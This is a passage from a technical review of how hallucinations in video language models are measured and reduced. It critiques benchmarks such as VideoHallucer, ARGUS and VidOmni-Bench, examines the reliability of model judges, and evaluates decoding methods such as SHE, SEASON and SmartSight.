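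Time explains only part of the remaining gap, since only a fifth of VideoHallucer's pairs test it. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored lower on facts that are true but not shown in the video (16.5%) than on questions about time (18.5%). Its scores also rose when Wang and colleagues prompted it to describe the video and explain its answer before answering again, from 37.8% to 52.0% overall and from 18.5% to 44% on questions about time.

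All these figures are for models from 2024, and the newest entry on the *VideoHallucer* leaderboard dates from June of that year. *Beneath the Scores*, from September 2026, has more recent tests of open systems:

| System | Basic questions | Misleading questions | Pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 74.6 | 68.8 | 49.6 |
| Video-R1 | 81.1 | 55.5 | 42.6 |
| EVA | 88.3 | 45.8 | 39.1 |

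Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model, comes close to GPT-4o's 2024 score. EVA, the video agent, did best on questions about real content and worst on misleading questions, so its low paired score comes more from a tendency to answer "yes" than from poor recognition. None of these systems is a leading model of late 2026, so their scores don't show whether VideoHallucer is still hard for the best models.

Newer papers don't always score the benchmark the same way. *Relaxing Anchor-Frame Dominance for Mitigating Hallucinations in Video Large Language Models* (2026) reports paired accuracy for LLaVA models but only accuracy on misleading questions for Qwen models. By that second measure, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's result in the table would be 68.8% instead of 49.6%, and a model that always said "no" would get 100%. Cai and colleagues use paired scoring, but with 976 pairs instead of the original 1,000.

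### Does a correct answer depend on the sequence?

A model can answer a question about a video correctly without using the order of its frames, or even the frames themselves. Researchers can test for this by shuffling or removing the frames and seeing whether the score falls.

Wang and colleagues gave two image models only the middle frame of each video. One of them, LLaVA-1.5, answered 61.5% of the question pairs about objects and their relations, which include actions, correctly. GPT-4o got 66.0% with 16 frames, and Gemini 1.5 Pro got 52.0% with up to 128. They suggest that image models benefit from more training data and that videos contain more distracting material. A simpler explanation is that many of these questions can be answered without a sequence of frames. Wang and colleagues did not report this test for the time category, where it would have been most useful.

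HAVEN points the same way. LLaVA-1.5, a model built for single images, scored higher than 11 of the other 15 models.

TOC-Bench's filters removed most of the obvious shortcuts, but they can't guarantee that the remaining questions require seeing the sequence. Chen and colleagues kept questions that Qwen3-VL-8B got wrong under every condition, and a better model might answer some of those from one frame. One group of questions asks whether a returning object is the same one as before. A model given a single frame got 87% of them right, and several others got 100%. These percentages are consistent with a group of only 23 questions, and a model could probably do well by habitually answering "the same one".

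*Beneath the Scores* describes a more thorough experiment, with 2,522 questions about 227 long videos. For each question, the researchers knew which part of the video contained the answer, typically about ten seconds out of 26 minutes. They then changed which part the systems received. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Footage provided | EVA | VideoMind | Video-R1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
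| The part with the answer | 46.6 | 49.3 | 47.2 |
| The whole video | 27.0 | 34.8 | 33.3 |
| A random part of the same length | 29.0 | 31.4 | 30.6 |
| A part known to lack the answer | 27.2 | 30.6 | 30.7 |

When the footage lacked the answer, the systems still scored about 60% as high as they did with the right footage. Guessing, general knowledge and visual cues in the rest of the video could all contribute. In a separate check, the researchers found that the video might not support 42% to 65% of the correct answers.

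They also removed frames from the part of the video that contains the answer. Removing three quarters of those frames lowered accuracy only slightly. Replacing frames with others from elsewhere in the same video lowered it more, so a model may handle missing frames better than plausible frames from the wrong moment. The small effect of missing frames also suggests that most of these questions, which come from a general benchmark, depend on what a few frames show rather than on motion.

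For questions about direction, playing the frames backwards is a better control than removing or shuffling them, because it changes the correct answer. In reverse, a person opening a drawer appears to close it, and a model that relies only on the kitchen and the drawer will give the same answer to both versions. HallusionBench, an earlier benchmark that Li and colleagues describe, used this method with four-frame clips.

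## Benchmarks that check free descriptions sentence by sentence

Fixed questions can reveal only the invented details that the question writers anticipated. In one clip, a single chameleon changes from red to pink to green as it moves along a branch. LLaVA-OneVision correctly answered that there was one chameleon, but when it described the clip freely, it added a second red chameleon and then a green one.

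To find errors like this, researchers have to let a model write a description and then check it. Mementos checks keywords, and NOAH checks events. Checking whole sentences keeps the subject, action and details together, so the right verb attached to the wrong animal no longer counts as correct. The chameleon example comes from ARGUS, in which a language model checks each sentence against a description written or corrected by people. For VidOmni-Bench, people checked each sentence against the video.

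### How ARGUS scores a description

Rawal and colleagues collected 500 videos, which average 26 seconds, with references that average 477 words. They ask a model to describe each video in great detail. GPT-4o then reads the reference and the model's description, without the video, and decides three things about each sentence of the description:

- its type: a summary, a visual description, or a dynamic action (something that happens or changes);
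- a verdict: the reference supports the sentence, contradicts it, or leaves it undetermined;
- the evidence: the line of the reference that supports it, if there is one.

A contradicted or undetermined sentence costs 1. A supported summary or visual description costs nothing, wherever it appears. Supported actions also have to come in the right order, and each pair that the description reverses costs 0.1. An algorithm looks for the cheapest way to match sentences to reference lines, so an action that is badly out of place costs no more than a false one. Leaving such extreme cases aside, the hallucination cost is

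$$\text{Cost-H}=100\times\frac{F+0.1\,R}{(n-d)+0.1\,\frac{d(d-1)}{2}}$$

$F$ is the number of unsupported sentences, $R$ the number of reversed pairs, $n$ the number of sentences in the description and $d$ the number of supported actions. The omission cost uses the reverse check, in which GPT-4o checks whether the model's description supports each sentence of the reference.

Here is an invented example:

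| Reference | Model's description |
| --- | --- |
| 1. The kitchen has white tiles. | A. The kitchen has white tiles. |
| 2. A woman fills a kettle. | B. A woman takes a cup from a shelf. |
| 3. She takes a cup from a shelf. | C. She fills a kettle. |
| 4. She opens a window. | D. She drinks from the cup. |
| 5. A cat walks past. | |

Sentence D has no support, which adds a penalty of 1. B and C are true but in reverse order, which adds 0.1. With four sentences and two supported actions, the hallucination cost is 1.1/2.1, or 52%. The description leaves out the window and the cat, so the omission cost is 2.1/3.1, or 68%.

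Only one sentence in four is unsupported, so 52% looks too high. This happens because the first part of the denominator leaves out supported actions. If B and C had been true statements about the furniture, the score would have been 1/4, or 25%. As published, the formula doesn't give the percentage of false sentences, and it gives a worse score to a model that uses its true sentences to report actions.

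### Results for 23 models

Rawal and colleagues tested 23 models, usually with 16 frames per video, and ran the commercial ones in February 2025. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest hallucination cost, 41%, followed by GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini at about 44%. A small version of InternVL2 had the highest, 80%. Most models had a higher omission cost than hallucination cost. Gemini 2.0 Flash's omission cost was about 60%.

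Reporting the two costs separately shows when a model has a low hallucination cost because it describes little. One version of LLaVA-NeXT-Video had a hallucination cost of 45%, close to GPT-4o's, but an omission cost of 85%. Across the models, however, the two costs had a positive correlation of 0.65, so weaker models tended to both invent more and leave out more.

Reversed actions account for only about 1% to 4% of the total cost, according to the supplement to *ARGUS*. Rawal and colleagues suggest that weak models get too few actions right to reverse them, while strong models usually keep them in order. The weighting must also contribute, since ten reversed pairs add only as much to the total as one unsupported sentence. A low hallucination cost is therefore weak evidence that a model understands the order of events.

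### True details that the reference leaves out

As in Mementos, a true detail that the reference omits can count as a hallucination, because GPT-4o never receives the video. Its instructions allow for obvious details, such as calling an airplane large when the reference mentions an airplane. But a flower in the background may count as a hallucination if the reference doesn't mention it.

One of the main results in ARGUS is that about two thirds of the errors are "undetermined", with a larger share for the better models. Rawal and colleagues infer that models fabricate more than they contradict, but the same pattern would appear if better models described more true details that the reference writers had skipped.

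To check GPT-4o's verdicts, 26 graduate students watched videos and agreed with 91% of them. In nearly all the disagreements, GPT-4o had marked a sentence as a hallucination and the students considered it true. These cases made up about 8% of all sentences, and most were visual descriptions. At that rate, if GPT-4o marked 40% of the sentences in a description, about one mark in five would be a false alarm. The students could see each verdict before giving their own, which may have made them more likely to agree.

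Longer descriptions mention more such details, but they also contain more real errors. In *Omni-Captioner*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that as Gemini 2.5 Pro's descriptions got longer, they covered more of the true details, but a larger share of the details they mentioned was wrong. Lower precision on a long description can therefore come from such details or from real errors.

One response is to write denser references. *CapRL++* (2026), which trains models to write detailed captions, uses Gemini 3 Flash to rewrite the references of an existing benchmark, Dream-1K. Its models' captions still score lower on precision, which the paper attributes to their density. A reference written by a model can also contain invented details, and a description that correctly omits them loses marks.

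Ma and colleagues instead limit the check to details with a known answer. Their benchmark, Omni-Cloze, has about 70,000 multiple-choice blanks for 2,000 clips, and a language model fills them in using only the description. Each blank has a "Not Given" option, so a missing detail counts as an omission and a wrong one as a hallucination. Details that no blank covers don't affect the score, so the benchmark doesn't penalize extra true details, but it also doesn't detect extra inventions.

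### VidOmni-Bench: checking against the video

The most direct solution is to have people watch the video. Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *VidOmni-Bench*, did this in September 2026 for 500 videos lasting from 4 seconds to 90 minutes. They wanted to separate the effect of length from the effect of what happens, so they chose 100 videos of each of five types:

- static scenes, where little or nothing moves;
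- body motion, such as walking or turning;
- hands handling objects;
- crowds, where several people act at once;
- several scenes, with cuts between them.

Each type has a balanced mix of short (up to 3 minutes), medium (4 to 30 minutes) and long (30 minutes or more) videos. Five models described every video, producing 2,500 descriptions. Annotators marked each sentence as correct, incorrect or unknown. Kim and colleagues dropped the unknown sentences, which left about 64,000.

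The table shows the results. The sentences per description are calculated from the paper's totals.

| Model | Sentences per description | Average share of sentences wrong | Descriptions with an error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19 | 24.1% | 91.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 24 | 26.5% | 94.0% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 11 | 39.5% | 85.6% |
| Keye-VL 1.5 8B | 38 | 40.6% | 92.6% |
| video-SALMONN 2+ 72B | 38 | 44.9% | 92.2% |

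Gemini 3 Flash had the lowest share of wrong sentences, but about a quarter of its average description was still wrong. None of the five models was among the strongest of late 2026, so stronger models may do better.

The models rank differently in the two error columns. InternVL3.5's descriptions were only 11 sentences long, so it had the fewest descriptions with an error, even though its sentences were wrong much more often than Gemini's. Errors also seem to cluster in some descriptions. If each sentence in a 19-sentence description had an independent 24.1% chance of being wrong, 99.5% of descriptions would contain an error. Gemini's actual figure was 91.1%, so some of its descriptions must have been error-free or very short, and others much worse than average.

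The figures for the last two models need some care. Both often got stuck repeating a sentence. If the video had moved on, the annotators marked every repetition as wrong, so one failure could count as dozens of errors. The paper also reports the same number of sentences for both models, 18,974, which may be a copying mistake.

#### How reliable are the human labels?

The main text says that five annotators judged each sentence, but the appendix says that at least two people judged each description. The appendix fits the workloads better, because five trusted annotators with at most 1,000 descriptions each could read all 2,500 twice, but not five times.

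The annotators agreed on 76% of the judgments. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance and is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.50, which is moderate. Kim and colleagues reviewed the disputed sentences themselves, so the final labels should be better than these figures suggest. Still, with this much disagreement, the small difference between Gemini's 24.1% and Qwen's 26.5% is not enough to show which model is more accurate.

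### Static and temporal errors

For each incorrect sentence, the annotators also marked the wrong words and sorted the errors into ten types. Five concern what a single frame can show, and five concern change over time:

| Static type | Example | Temporal type | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Object | Two blue cars become three red ones | Action | Walking becomes running |
| Relation | A cup under a table is "on" it | Order | Two events swap places |
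| Location | A cup on the right is "on the left" | Causality | Opening umbrellas causes rain |
| Direction | A person looks the wrong way | Frequency | One jump becomes three |
| Illusion | A bird appears where there is none | State change | A traffic light changes in reverse |

This division differs from the one between object and behavioural hallucination because a completely invented action counts as static. It falls under "illusion", which covers any object, event or action that does not exist. "Action" covers real actions that the model describes wrongly or incompletely. If the model described an event that happens in the video but put it at the wrong time, the annotators counted it as an order error.

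A substantial share of the errors involved wrong actions, wrong order or wrong frequency. Kim and colleagues see this as a sign that models have difficulty with time. That is plausible, but the rule about repeated sentences also counts frequency errors when a model is merely stuck in a loop.

For videos of similar length, the share of wrong sentences generally rose with complexity, from static scenes to videos with several scenes. It was high for videos with several scenes whether they were short or long. Length alone therefore can't explain the errors, which agrees with ELV-Halluc's finding that the number of events mattered more than duration.

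However, the types of video differ in more than complexity. Many of the hand videos come from head-mounted cameras and some of the crowd videos are surveillance footage, while the static scenes include people holding a pose for the camera. Poor picture quality or an unusual viewpoint could explain some of the increase. Comparing single-scene and multi-scene versions cut from the same footage would better isolate the effect of complexity.

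### Marking the exact false words

A sentence is a rather coarse unit for counting errors. The descriptions in VidOmni-Bench average 579 words, with about 22 words per sentence, so one sentence can contain several claims. A single wrong colour makes the whole sentence count as wrong. If the model had split the same claims into four short sentences, only one of them would be wrong, and its error rate would be lower for the same mistake.

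*Hallucination Localization in Video Captioning* (Nakada, Saito and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can identify which words in a caption are wrong. In its example, a woman plays the drums in an unidentifiable place, but the caption describes a man playing the drums in a school. The only errors are "man", which contradicts the video, and "in the school", which nobody can verify from the video.

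People marked the false words in 1,167 one-sentence captions by two early models, Video-LLaMA and VideoChat, and 500 of these captions served as a test. The models tested without special training either ignored the required format or did poorly. VideoLLaMA3 exactly identified only 1.3% of the false passages.

To train the models, Nakada and colleagues took 10,000 captions that matched their videos well and used a language model to insert errors into them. The models learned to mark these errors. After training, VideoLLaMA3's marks matched 30.1% of the false passages exactly and overlapped with 45.6%. Of the words it marked, 68.6% were false, but it found only 34.3% of the false words.

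Overall accuracy makes the task look easier than it is, because most words in a caption are true. Before training, VideoLLaMA2.1 labelled 79.1% of the words correctly but found only 1.4% of the false ones.

Real errors were also better training material than inserted ones. Trained on 500 examples marked by people, VideoLLaMA3 reached a combined score of 55.6%, against 42.5% with 500 artificial ones. It needed about 5,000 artificial examples to match the higher score, probably because models make characteristic mistakes, such as calling a bassoon a cello, that randomly inserted errors only partly resemble.

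### Models as judges

Human checking is slow, so many benchmarks rely on a model as judge. Kim and colleagues used their labels to test how well models can do this job when they have the video. Each model received a video and a description and had to say which sentences were wrong. Precision here is the share of flagged sentences that really are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong sentences that the model flagged. The scores are percentages, averaged over descriptions:

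| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash, with sound | 54.7 | 39.9 | 41.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54.6 | 37.2 | 39.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 39.3 | 33.2 | 28.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 35.4 | 19.6 | 21.7 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 32.3 | 18.1 | 19.4 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 25.0 | 12.7 | 14.1 |
| video-SALMONN 2+ 72B | 8.3 | 5.4 | 5.8 |

The best F1 was 41.7%. About 35% of the sentences in an average description were wrong, so a program that flagged every sentence would have a precision of 35%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of about 52%. Averaging over descriptions would lower that F1 somewhat, but it might still be higher than every model's F1 in the table. Gemini is more useful than that program because its flags are right more often. Its F1 is low mainly because it misses most of the false sentences.

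A model could do well on ordinary video questions and still do badly on this benchmark. With sound, video-SALMONN 2+ 72B scored 79.7% on the general test Video-MME, but its F1 here was only 3.7%. Kim and colleagues also raised Qwen3-VL-32B's sampling rate from 1 to 10 frames per second and found no consistent improvement.

Larger models were usually better at finding errors in a finished text, though InternVL3.5 did worse with 38 billion parameters than with 14 billion. In all three model families that Kim and colleagues compared, the largest version improved more on static errors than on temporal ones. These results don't show that larger models also write descriptions with fewer static errors.

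#### Checking their own descriptions

Models were worse at checking descriptions they had written themselves. Gemini 3 Flash had an F1 score above 40% on other models' descriptions and 21.9% on its own. Qwen3-VL-32B scored 5.3% on its own descriptions, and InternVL3.5-38B 7.7%. Kim and colleagues call this self-preference bias.

Part of Gemini's drop, but probably not all of it, comes from there being fewer errors to find. F1 tends to be lower when errors are rarer, and Gemini's descriptions had the fewest. Flagging every sentence would give an F1 of about 39% on Gemini's descriptions and 55% on those of the other four.

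Kim and colleagues also added a second model and counted a sentence as wrong if either model flagged it. Adding InternVL3.5 raised the F1 on Qwen3-VL's descriptions from 5.3% to 26.2%, while adding GPT-5 mini raised the F1 on Gemini's descriptions only from 21.9% to 25.1%. GPT-5 mini also missed most of the errors that Gemini missed, so the evidence that a model overlooks errors others can find is much stronger for Qwen3-VL than for Gemini.

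"Self-preference" may also be the wrong name, because a model that mistakes a bassoon for a cello while writing will probably make the same mistake while checking. It would then approve the word "cello" whoever had written it. To distinguish this repeated mistake from a model's real preference for its own text, researchers could have another model reword the false claims and see whether the first model still accepts them.

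#### What this means for benchmarks with a model as judge

Suppose a benchmark used Gemini 3 Flash to watch each video and count the wrong sentences. With the average precision and recall above, it would flag about 26% of the sentences when 35% were wrong:

$$\frac{0.35\times0.399}{0.547}\approx0.26$$

The total would look reasonable, but nearly half of the flagged sentences would be true, and the judge would have missed 60% of the false ones. Comparisons between models would be even worse if one of them was Gemini. A benchmark of this kind needs a sample of human labels from the same videos and should not let a model grade its own descriptions.

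The results don't apply directly to ARGUS or NOAH, where the judge has the easier task of only comparing two texts. On 50 clips, four other language models ranked the tested systems in nearly the same order as GPT-4o, with correlations of at least 0.92. *Learning to Rank Caption Chains for Video-Text Alignment* (2026) uses Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge for ARGUS. Similar rankings don't guarantee similar scores, so figures from papers with different judges aren't safely comparable.

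Agreement between judges also can't show what the references are missing, because all the judges use the same ones. Some of the ARGUS references are GPT-4o drafts that people corrected, so, as in Mementos, the scores may be biased towards the model that drafted the references, whichever model is the judge.

### Do the benchmarks agree about which systems hallucinate least?

In September 2026, *Beneath the Scores* compared five open systems on three hallucination benchmarks. Lower scores are better on ARGUS, and higher scores are better on the other two.

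| System | ARGUS, hallucination cost | ELV-Halluc, pairs correct | VideoHallucer, pairs correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51.2 | 14.2 | 49.6 |
| EVA | 53.1 | 0.6 | 39.1 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 55.5 | 8.1 | 46.6 |
| VideoMind-7B | 55.6 | 11.4 | 46.8 |
| Video-R1 | 66.2 | 15.2 | 42.6 |

EVA came second on ARGUS and last on the other two. Video-R1 came last on ARGUS and first on ELV-Halluc. Only Qwen2.5-VL did comparatively well on all three.

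Some of the ARGUS ranking is probably noise. The first four systems are less than five points apart, and EVA's cost ranged from 48.0% to 53.9% depending on how many frames and tool calls the researchers allowed. An appendix table gives 48.8% instead of 53.1% for what the paper describes as EVA's default settings, which would put EVA first. Five systems are also too few to estimate reliably how well the benchmarks agree.

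EVA's results may nevertheless reflect a real difference between the tasks. ARGUS checks what a system writes in a free description, while VideoHallucer also tests whether it rejects a false suggestion, which was EVA's main weakness on that benchmark. Tarsier2 showed a similar difference between the two tasks in MoHallBench. Whether such a system hallucinates least depends on the task, so the most relevant benchmark is the one that resembles the intended use.

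EVA's 0.6% on ELV-Halluc is far below chance, so it needs a different explanation. *Beneath the Scores* suggests that the benchmark may fail on systems that search a video in several steps. It illustrates such a failure with another measure, DR.V, which checks the claims in an answer against sampled frames. On the videos it was designed for, DR.V separated three systems by more than 20 points. On longer videos, it rated nearly every answer as a hallucination. The rating barely changed when the researchers supplied the part of the video that contained the answer, although the systems' accuracy rose by about 17 points. The likely cause is that long answers contain many claims, and a few frames from a long video can't support them all.

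The researchers recommend running this kind of test before applying a hallucination measure to new material. The test involves changing something known to affect the answers and checking whether the score changes.

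## Methods for reducing invented objects and actions

A model usually invents fewer objects and actions when it writes less, so a lower hallucination score doesn't prove that a method works. The description must also keep its accurate content. Few of the methods proposed so far have evidence on both points.

Researchers have tried four ways to reduce hallucinations: editing the image features inside the model, changing how it picks each word, having it write several answers and keeping one, and training it further. The first three leave the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) unchanged. Most of the tests used open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, so they don't show how much these methods would help the strongest models of late 2026.

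### Removing an action from the image features

You et al. designed SHE (Sequence Hallucination Eradication) to counter a model's reliance on learned associations. It works with embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words and image patches inside the model.

After the model writes a caption, SHE averages the embeddings of the words for one action, such as "washes the bowl", into a single vector $e$. It compares $e$ with every image patch in every frame, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. The highest similarity becomes the action's confidence score. If no patch matches well, SHE treats the action as invented and changes the image features:

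$$E' = E-\alpha\,\frac{E\cdot e}{\lVert e\rVert^2}\,e \qquad\qquad \alpha=\alpha_{\text{base}}\,(1-\text{confidence})$$

$E$ is the feature vector of a patch, and the subtracted term is $\alpha$ times the component of $E$ along $e$. SHE makes the same correction in neighbouring frames, and includes more of them when the action's embedding has higher entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The model then continues with the corrected features.

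Suppose $E$ is (3, 4) and $e$ is (1, 0). With $\alpha=1$, SHE removes the action's direction and leaves the rest unchanged, giving (0, 4). This is the orthogonal projection that You and colleagues describe. But they set $\alpha_{\text{base}}$ between 4 and 5, so in practice SHE often does more than remove the suspected action. With $\alpha_{\text{base}}=4$ and a confidence of 0.5, $\alpha$ is 2 and the result is (−3, 4), which points away from the action as strongly as $E$ pointed towards it.

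SHE's detection step matches an action to single patches, so it should be better at finding actions that one frame can rule out than errors about what changes between frames.

You et al. measured the results with BEACH, their counterpart to CHAIR for behaviours. BEACH_S is the share of captions with an invented behaviour. BEACH_I is the number of invented behaviours divided by the number of annotated ones, so three invented behaviours against two annotated ones would give 150%. Neither version counts behaviours that the captions omit.

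The table gives BEACH_S on Mementos, in percent, for SHE and three earlier methods. VCD compares predictions from the real image with those from a noisy copy. OPERA penalizes a model for relying too heavily on a few earlier tokens and can go back and choose tokens again. DeCo adjusts the final word scores with information from earlier layers.

| Method | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA-OneVision | LLaVA-Video |
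| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeCo | 45.9 | 50.7 | 53.2 |
| VCD | 43.3 | 45.5 | 47.8 |
| OPERA | 38.9 | 53.9 | 56.7 |
| SHE | 35.9 | 42.3 | 46.9 |

SHE has the lowest rate for each model, by 1 to 3 points. With Qwen2.5-VL, however, VCD had a smaller share of captions with an invented object, at 29.4% compared with 31.8% for SHE. The reduction of over 10% that You and colleagues report has no clear baseline, because figures for the untreated models are not given.

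The figures have a more serious problem. An appendix repeats the comparison with higher numbers and no explanation. Of its 24 BEACH figures for Mementos, 23 are 1.08 times the corresponding figures in the main table, to two decimal places. A second round of measurements would not produce a constant ratio. For LLaVA-OneVision, the main table also lists identical BEACH scores for VCD on two datasets. Together with the mislabelled table elsewhere in the paper, these problems are reason enough not to rely on SHE's results until somebody else reproduces them.

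You and colleagues also varied the strength of the correction, $\alpha_{\text{base}}$. Higher values eliminated more invented behaviours, but when the researchers read the output, they found that too strong a correction had made it uninformative. Such output would score well on BEACH, because a caption that mentions no behaviours contains no invented ones.

### Contrasting the video with a damaged copy

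If a word stays just as likely after the video becomes hard to see, the model probably didn't get it from the video. Contrastive decoding uses this idea to correct each word as the model writes. VCD introduced the technique for single images, and later methods have adapted it to video. The basic formula is

$$\tilde z(w)=(1+\alpha)\,z(w)-\alpha\,z^-(w)$$

$z(w)$ is the model's raw score for word $w$ given the real video, and $z^-(w)$ is its score given a damaged copy, with the same text so far. Suppose "opens" scores 2.0 and "closes" scores 1.8 with the real video, but they score 2.2 and 1.0 with the damaged copy. Ordinary decoding would choose "opens". With $\alpha=1$, the adjusted scores are 1.8 for "opens" and 2.6 for "closes", so the model writes "closes", the word that depended more on the video. Many versions first exclude words that were unlikely given the real video, because an absurd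 word could otherwise be chosen if its score fell even further with the damaged copy.

The choice of damage determines which errors the method can correct. Wu, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *SEASON*, use two copies. One has random noise, as in VCD. In the other, each frame stays recognizable but the differences between frames get weaker. At every layer $l$ of the image encoder, they blend the features of frame $t$ with the average of all the frames:

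$$h_{l,t}=(1-\beta)\,h'_{l,t}+\beta\,d_l$$

$h'_{l,t}$ is the frame's own feature, $d_l$ is the average, and $\beta$ is 0.25 or 0.33. In a video of a drawer opening, the closed drawer at the start and the open drawer at the end would both move towards something in between. The prediction then combines all three versions:

$$p=\text{softmax}\big[(1+\alpha)\,z^{\text{real}}-\alpha\,(w_S\,z^{\text{noisy}}+w_T\,z^{\text{blended}})\big]$$

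Softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the weights $w_S$ and $w_T$ add up to 1. SEASON resets the weights for each token, based on how much each copy changes the spread of the previous token's attention over the frames. If blending the frames changes this spread more than adding noise does, the blended copy gets the larger weight.

These are the results for three models with 7 billion parameters, in percent, without and with SEASON:

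| Test | LLaVA-OneVision | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA-Video |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VidHalluc, order | 53.0 → 77.5 | 59.0 → 77.7 | 38.0 → 50.3 |
| VidHalluc, scene changes | 63.7 → 60.3 | 74.9 → 71.9 | 51.2 → 49.9 |
| VideoHallucer, time | 52.5 → 55.5 | 46.5 → 49.5 | 61.5 → 62.0 |
| VideoHallucer, all | 46.4 → 48.5 | 53.1 → 54.8 | 51.4 → 51.4 |
| EventHallusion, yes/no | 60.2 → 69.2 | 63.3 → 66.0 | 63.6 → 67.0 |

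The gains on VidHalluc's order task are large, but the blended copy accounts for little of them. LLaVA-OneVision reached 75.7% with only the noisy copy and 77.7% with only the blended copy, while Qwen2.5-VL reached 77.0% and 79.3%. On VideoHallucer's questions about time, SEASON gained at most 3 points. Errors on the order task may be easier to fix, since models often fail it by listing only one of the two actions. Contrastive decoding might get them to list both without making them better at judging order, though Wu and colleagues don't report how the wrong answers changed.

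The settings for $\alpha$ and $\beta$ could differ between benchmarks. Wu and colleagues tuned the rival methods in a similar way, so the comparison between methods is fair, but the gains over the untreated models are probably slightly overstated.

Scores for scene changes fell for all three models. These are the only scores in the table that depend partly on the model's own wording, because the model has to name the settings. The only other evidence on free text is seven examples that Wu and colleagues selected. In each, LLaVA-OneVision had to pick the correct statement about a video from three options and write a caption. In one video, a flower wilts and then an eye opens. With SEASON, the caption gets the order right but describes a flower "in full bloom". In another, a street fills with people and later with vehicles. Without SEASON, the model wrongly wrote that both were there at once.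 The SEASON caption mentions pedestrians and says that cars "occasionally pass", which avoids the error mainly by not stating an order.

#### Using attention to design the damage

Cai and colleagues proposed another version in October 2026, called ARP-CD. Noise and frame blending follow the same recipe for every video. ARP-CD instead calculates the damage separately for each video and question, by looking for a small change to the visual tokens that makes the model pay less attention to them just before it answers:

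$$\max_U\; -\log m(H+sU)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{RMS}(U)\le\epsilon$$

$H$ contains the visual tokens, $s$ is their typical size, and $U$ is the change. The share of attention that goes to the visual tokens is $m$, and $\epsilon$ limits the average size of the change. ARP-CD improves $U$ in several steps using gradients, which measure how each small adjustment would affect $m$. The changed tokens then serve as the damaged copy.

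With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ARP-CD raised the VideoHallucer score from 52.0% to 53.3% and the EventHallusion score from 49.2% to 52.3%. With LLaVA-NeXT-Video, it raised the EventHallusion score from 32.9% to 52.2% but lowered the VideoHallucer score from 26.4% to 25.7%. Because the EventHallusion score combines yes/no questions with descriptions, a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that the descriptions improved.

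The choice of change clearly mattered. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, ARP-CD raised the EventHallusion score from 40.2% to 51.5%, while a random change of the same size raised it only to 41.4%. When Cai and colleagues reversed the goal and had the model answer from tokens that attracted more attention, its accuracy fell in three of four tests. This result is evidence against a popular explanation of hallucination, and it suggests that directing more attention to the images is not enough if it goes to the wrong parts of them.

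### Choosing among several answers

A model can produce different answers to the same prompt if it picks words at random in proportion to their probabilities. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SmartSight*, generate ten answers this way and keep the one whose attention was spread most evenly over the video. They had noticed that hallucinated answers often came with attention concentrated on one frame or on a stretch where little changed. Their score adds two entropies:

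$$S(y)=-\sum_{t}\hat a_t\log \hat a_t\;-\;\sum_{k}\hat a_{s_k}\log \hat a_{s_k}$$

$\hat a_t$ is the share of visual attention that frame $t$ received while the model wrote answer $y$, and $\hat a_{s_k}$ is the share that segment $k$, a run of similar frames, received. For a video of four frames, the first sum is 1.39 if attention is equal and 0.59 if it is split 85%, 5%, 5% and 5%. A higher score is supposed to mean fewer hallucinations.

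A model's attention to the images tends to drop as its answer gets longer. SmartSight scores each of the ten answers once that attention has stayed, for ten tokens in a row, below 1.2 times the attention to the text written so far. It then lets the model complete only the answer with the best score.

Sun and colleagues tested free descriptions on VRIPT-HAL, a benchmark that compares them with human-written references. These are the percentages without and with SmartSight:

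| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 75.0 → 73.8 | 35.6 → 38.5 | 47.9 → 50.0 |
| Video-R1 | 71.8 → 69.7 | 40.3 → 43.0 | 51.3 → 52.9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 69.0 → 67.6 | 22.0 → 26.0 | 32.9 → 36.8 |

F1 improved for all three models, but only because they left out less. Precision fell for all three, so these results don't show that the models invented less, though some of the unmatched content may be true details missing from the references. The figures don't match Sun and colleagues' headline claim that SmartSight lowers Qwen2.5-VL's hallucinations by 10.59% on this benchmark.

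The attention score carries some information about answer quality. Picking one of the ten answers at random gave an F1 of 41.2%, compared with 47.9% when Qwen2.5-VL always chose the most likely word. Picking the answer by its attention score gave an F1 about two points above that 47.9%.

However, spreading attention evenly isn't always desirable. If a woman falls off a paddle board in two seconds of a one-minute video, an answer about the fall should draw heavily on those two seconds. Sun and colleagues reply that the frames with the most attention are not necessarily the important ones. That is true, but their score can't distinguish important frames from unimportant ones.

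The remedy that Li and colleagues proposed with MIHBench relies on a similar assumption. It evens out the attention between images while the model generates its answer:

$$\tilde a_i=a_i+\alpha\,\frac{\bar r-r_k}{N_k}$$

Here $a_i$ is the attention to token $i$ of image $k$, $r_k$ is that image's total share of attention, $\bar r$ is the average share per image, and $N_k$ is the number of tokens in the image. With $\alpha=0.5$, two images that received 10% and 30% of the attention would instead receive 15% and 25%. The attention to every token in an image changes by the same amount, which preserves the differences between those tokens.

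Across four models and three tasks, accuracy improved by 0 to 2 points. The published table also lists a larger gain for LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave on object identity, from 51.9% to 55.3%, but the 55.3% is probably a misprint, because the precision, recall and share of "yes" answers in the same row imply an accuracy of 52.3%. In the existence task, Qwen2.5-VL recognized 55.3% of the objects that were in all the images, up from 51.7%, with no loss of precision, which fits the idea that the method helps with overlooked objects. Li and colleagues tested the method only on questions about sets of images, not on descriptions of video.

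### Training on videos that differ in one action

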